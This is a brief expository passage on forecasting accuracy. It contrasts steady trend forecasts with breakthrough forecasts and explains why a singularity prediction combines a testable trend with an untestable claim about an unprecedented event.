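Forecasts of major breakthroughs have a worse record than forecasts of steady trends. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* and found the magazine's forecasts poor. It suggests that watching for rapid, sustained improvement in components such as computer chips might work better. A singularity forecast involves both kinds of prediction, because it extends a measured trend and then claims that something unprecedented will happen when the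 trend reaches a certain level. Researchers have tested trend forecasts thousands of times, but they have no past cases for testing the claim about an unprecedented event.
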